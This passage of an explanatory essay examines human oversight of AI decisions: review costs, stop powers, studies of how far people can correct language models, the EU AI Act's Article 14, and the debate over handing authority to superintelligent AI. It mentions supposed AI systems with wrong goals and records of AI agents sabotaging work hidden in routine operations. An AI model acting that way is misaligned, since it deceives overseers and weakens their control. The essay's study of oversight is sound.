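| Review everything, safer system | 3 of 10 | 2,000 | 667 wrongful blocks |
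| Review only the risky decisions | 18 of 100 | 99 | 5.5 wrongful blocks |

With the safer system, reviewing every decision would lose this agency money even if the reviewers were unpaid. As systems improve, reviewing everything is therefore worthwhile only when errors would be very harmful, and reviewers depend more on some signal of which decisions to check.

### Keeping the power to stop a system

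A system with a preference gap tends to repeat the same kind of bad decision, so people can discover the problem without catching most instances of it. Suppose the agency's AI has a wrong goal that spoils 1% of its decisions, or 1,000 a year. A reviewer checks a random sample of 1,000 of that year's decisions and recognises a bad one only 30% of the time. She will probably correct only about 3 of the year's 1,000 bad decisions, but she has a 95% chance of flagging at least one. If she also wrongly flags 2% of the good decisions, investigators will have about 23 cases to examine, and a few of those will lead them to the fault.

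This only works if someone looks for a common cause among the flagged cases. Correcting decisions one at a time can hide the fact that the system has the wrong goal. If the bakery's staff reduced every oversized flour order without telling the manager, the manager might never ask why the software kept ordering too much. The calculation also fails if the bad decisions look right to everyone who checks them.

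Authority over a system also requires being able to work without it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system's goal is wrong in a way that costs a hospital group $50 million a year, and that people take a year to notice. If the group can then switch the system off, it loses $50 million. If it no longer has the staff and records to work without the system, and takes four more years to rebuild them, it loses $250 million. Keeping the ability to switch the system off is therefore worth 5% of the $200 million difference, or $10 million, even if reviewers never correct a decision.

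If a group has the right to switch the system off but can't function without it, the group has what Aghion and Tirole would call formal authority without real authority, and it could hold regular reviews for years before discovering this.

### Can people still correct a language model?

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much ordinary people could add to a language model's judgments. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual claims, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, answered each question 20 times, and the study took the most common answer as the model's answer. Three to five people, from a pool of more than 420 members of the public, also answered each question independently.

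The researchers left 300 questions out of the routing test because the AI got almost all of them right. They used 40% of the rest to set rules for when to follow the AI and when to follow people, then tested those rules on the remaining 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI, or about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

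The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect rule for deciding when people should take over would have scored about 78%, while the best real rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The AI's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to guide that decision. On the deception questions, which include records of AI agents that may be sabotaging their work, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong.

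People and the AI also seemed to notice different things on the deception questions. In one set, people picked up attempts at manipulation while the AI picked up technical threats, and they scored almost the same, with 50 and 49 right out of 60. In the sabotage records, people recognised patterns familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. People may therefore be able to contribute to this part of oversight, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell when to listen to them.

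Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. On 122 of these, participants were right 28.4% of the time without help. When they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they were right 38.3% of the time, slightly more than the AI's 37.7%.

Most of that improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on the 37.7% of questions the AI had answered correctly, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall improvement. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on the questions the AI had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues see this as overreliance, which may be too strong, because people did not get worse on the questions the AI got wrong. But an overseer who improves mainly by agreeing with the AI when it is right adds little protection against its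 errors.

In another version, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and passed those it was unsure of to people. This seemed to help with factual searches and long documents, although each result is based on few questions. It did not help detect deception. For example, when the AI broke down a suspicious conversation about gardening, it produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People who answer only the questions a system gives them may therefore miss a problem because none of those questions cover it.

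### Why routing worked better for fact-checking

An earlier study from Google DeepMind, *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with a narrower task. People and an AI that could search the web judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those checks that agreed with its final verdict. When its confidence was 62% or lower, the people's majority verdict replaced the AI's.

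| | Fact-checking | Mixed questions (Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Routing by confidence | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI where it was least confident | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on those same questions | 71.3% | 28.4% |

(The last figure is an average of individual answers, and the other figures for people are majority votes.)

In both studies the AI was better overall. But the fact-checkers were much better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so handing those sentences to them helped. In Xu's study, individuals did worse than the AI even on the questions it found hardest. An organisation therefore has to check that its reviewers are better than the system on the cases they receive, not just that the system is unsure about those cases.

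The fact-checking researchers then tried ten kinds of help with the 280 sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They did better when they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. This evidence helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. The other kinds of help are a concern because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, a reviewer "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer.

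As people became more practised, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A design that passes a test with new reviewers may therefore need retesting a few months later.

All of these reviewers were members of the public. Experts might do much better, especially on the scientific questions in Xu's study. But the AI systems were weaker than today's best, which probably make fewer errors for reviewers to find.

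### Letting the system decide when to ask

A system could also decide when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a maze in which an AI and a person each controlled a figure. The team won when either figure reached the target. On every turn, the AI could move its figure, ask the person to move and suggest a direction, or hand the turn over without a suggestion. The AI saw the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their figure.

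Three of the four models solved nearly every maze alone. When their own route was shorter than the person's or equal to it, these models almost always began by moving their own figure. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they began 77.5% to 82.5% of games by involving the person. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone and involved the person regardless of who was closer.

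A system may consult people rarely without ignoring them, or constantly just because it is weak. An organisation should therefore look at whether the system asks for help when people can provide it. The capable models still began alone in about a fifth of the games where the person was closer.

The experiment is limited because its only human players were four of the researchers. The maze also made it easy to see who had the advantage, because the model could count the steps. A model that is confidently wrong about a diagnosis has no comparable way to tell. In addition, no model began by handing over a turn without suggesting a direction. A system that chooses both when to consult people and what to suggest to them may be an efficient partner, but it leaves them little independent authority. To have more, people need to be able to examine cases the system did not refer to them.

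### What European law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company that supplies such a system must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
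- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These duties cover both purposes of oversight, since overriding an output corrects a mistake and the stop button preserves human authority. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

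The duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed high-risk areas and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance are late.

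Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how well they do it. A supplier could provide a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and reviewers might still catch almost none of the system's errors. In Skitka's flight simulator study, even training about automation bias prevented only some kinds of error.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness duty falls too heavily on suppliers, neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and will probably be hard to enforce. A hospital or employer decides how many cases each reviewer sees in an hour, and a supplier's warning can't make an impossible workload manageable.

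The rule requiring two people to check a match is more likely to help if they check it independently. If each person catches 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they will catch 51%. If they find the same false matches convincing, they will catch little more than 30%. Pairs in Skitka's simulator did no better than people working alone.

### The case against relying on reviewers

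Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green finds a weakness in each approach. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reviewing it. Officials with discretion often use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, while American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants and detained them. None of the policies that call for meaningful involvement define the term.

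Rules that require human oversight do harm by reassuring governments. A government may adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because a person will check its decisions. When the check fails, a junior official takes the blame instead of whoever sold or chose the algorithm.

Green's evidence fits the earlier finding that people often override accurate systems in the wrong cases, but it doesn't show that review always fails. In three of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, the clinician and the AI together did better than either alone. Green mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The criticism concerns people who judge individual decisions, so it has little bearing on the power to suspend a whole system.

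Green proposes instead that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A trial with the three arms described earlier could supply the evidence. The agency would have to renew that evidence, because approval before launch does not protect against later changes in the system.

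### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Citing unnamed sources, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described the view that they should as common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some employees reportedly agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems.

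Mills attributes to others an argument based on self-driving cars. Once these cars are clearly safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Similarly, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. Mills also cites a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. But Amodei also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

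Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought automating more tasks would save many lives, but that some uses might need to slow down or stop, especially AI that builds the next AI with too little supervision. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

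The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that the Anthropic chief's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report. His February remark is compatible with the distinction he drew if he meant tasks like driving. A passage in his 2024 essay about an economy in which AI systems distribute resources is harder to reconcile with that distinction, since it looks more like governing. However, he presented this economy as one possibility and said the distribution could be derived from human values.

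Other leaders had already publicly supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used about governance. Castro suggests that the two sides may be closer in practice than they sound.

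Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Anthropic and these rivals all sell systems that do more and more work without people, and all have commercial reasons to present their own position well.

The British government went further than the companies. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims for an international agreement. The first is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI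 does good.

The self-driving argument is strong for decisions that resemble driving. People agree that crashes are bad, there are enough journeys to compare the crash rates of humans and machines, and a government can take the cars off the road if allowing them turns out to be a mistake. Someone can therefore support letting AI drive every car and still insist that people keep the power to withdraw it.

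The case for delegation is weaker for decisions about how a society should be run. People disagree about what a good outcome would be, so no measure like the crash rate can show that the AI governs better. Handing over these decisions may also be irreversible. Amodei's own objection does not depend on outcomes, so no trial of accuracy could settle whether he is right. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, which means that people should govern themselves even if an AI would do it better.

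Calls for human control also face a difficulty, because a person can have the final say over every decision and still approve whatever the system proposes. Britain wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong, but participants in Xu's study found this hard. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then lose control without anyone having decided to give it up.

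### Designing oversight step by step

An organisation that wants to oversee an advanced system can take the following steps in order. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but no study described here tested the whole sequence.

1. For each class of decisions, write down whether people are there to correct errors, to keep authority, or both. This step is untested, but it determines what the organisation should measure later.
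2. Compare the people, the system, and the two together on the same cases. This is a well-tested way to find out whether review improves decisions, though it reveals little about very rare errors.
3. Count how many serious errors reviewers catch and how many good decisions they block, and compare the ratio with the costs. Researchers have often planted errors to measure how many people catch. Nobody in these studies tested whether planting them also keeps reviewers alert.
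4. Send people the cases where they do better than the system. Routing by confidence has been tested with mixed results. It helped in fact-checking and made almost no difference on Xu's wider range of questions, so the organisation should try its own rule on past cases first.
5. Give reviewers the evidence before, or instead of, the system's answer. This worked in the fact-checking study until people became practised. Asking reviewers to commit to their own answer first did not protect doctors from a failing AI in the heart-sound trial.
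6. Have a separate team examine a random sample of decisions, including ones the system was sure about, and look for patterns. Schlicker and colleagues recommend central monitoring, but their trial did not test it.
7. Name the people who can stop the system, agree in advance what would make them do it, and practise working without it. The studies described here did not test this with AI systems. A rehearsal would at least show whether the organisation can still manage alone.
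8. Repeat steps 2 to 5 after every major update. Bansal and colleagues showed experimentally that a more accurate version can make joint results worse, but how often to repeat the checks between updates is a matter of judgment.
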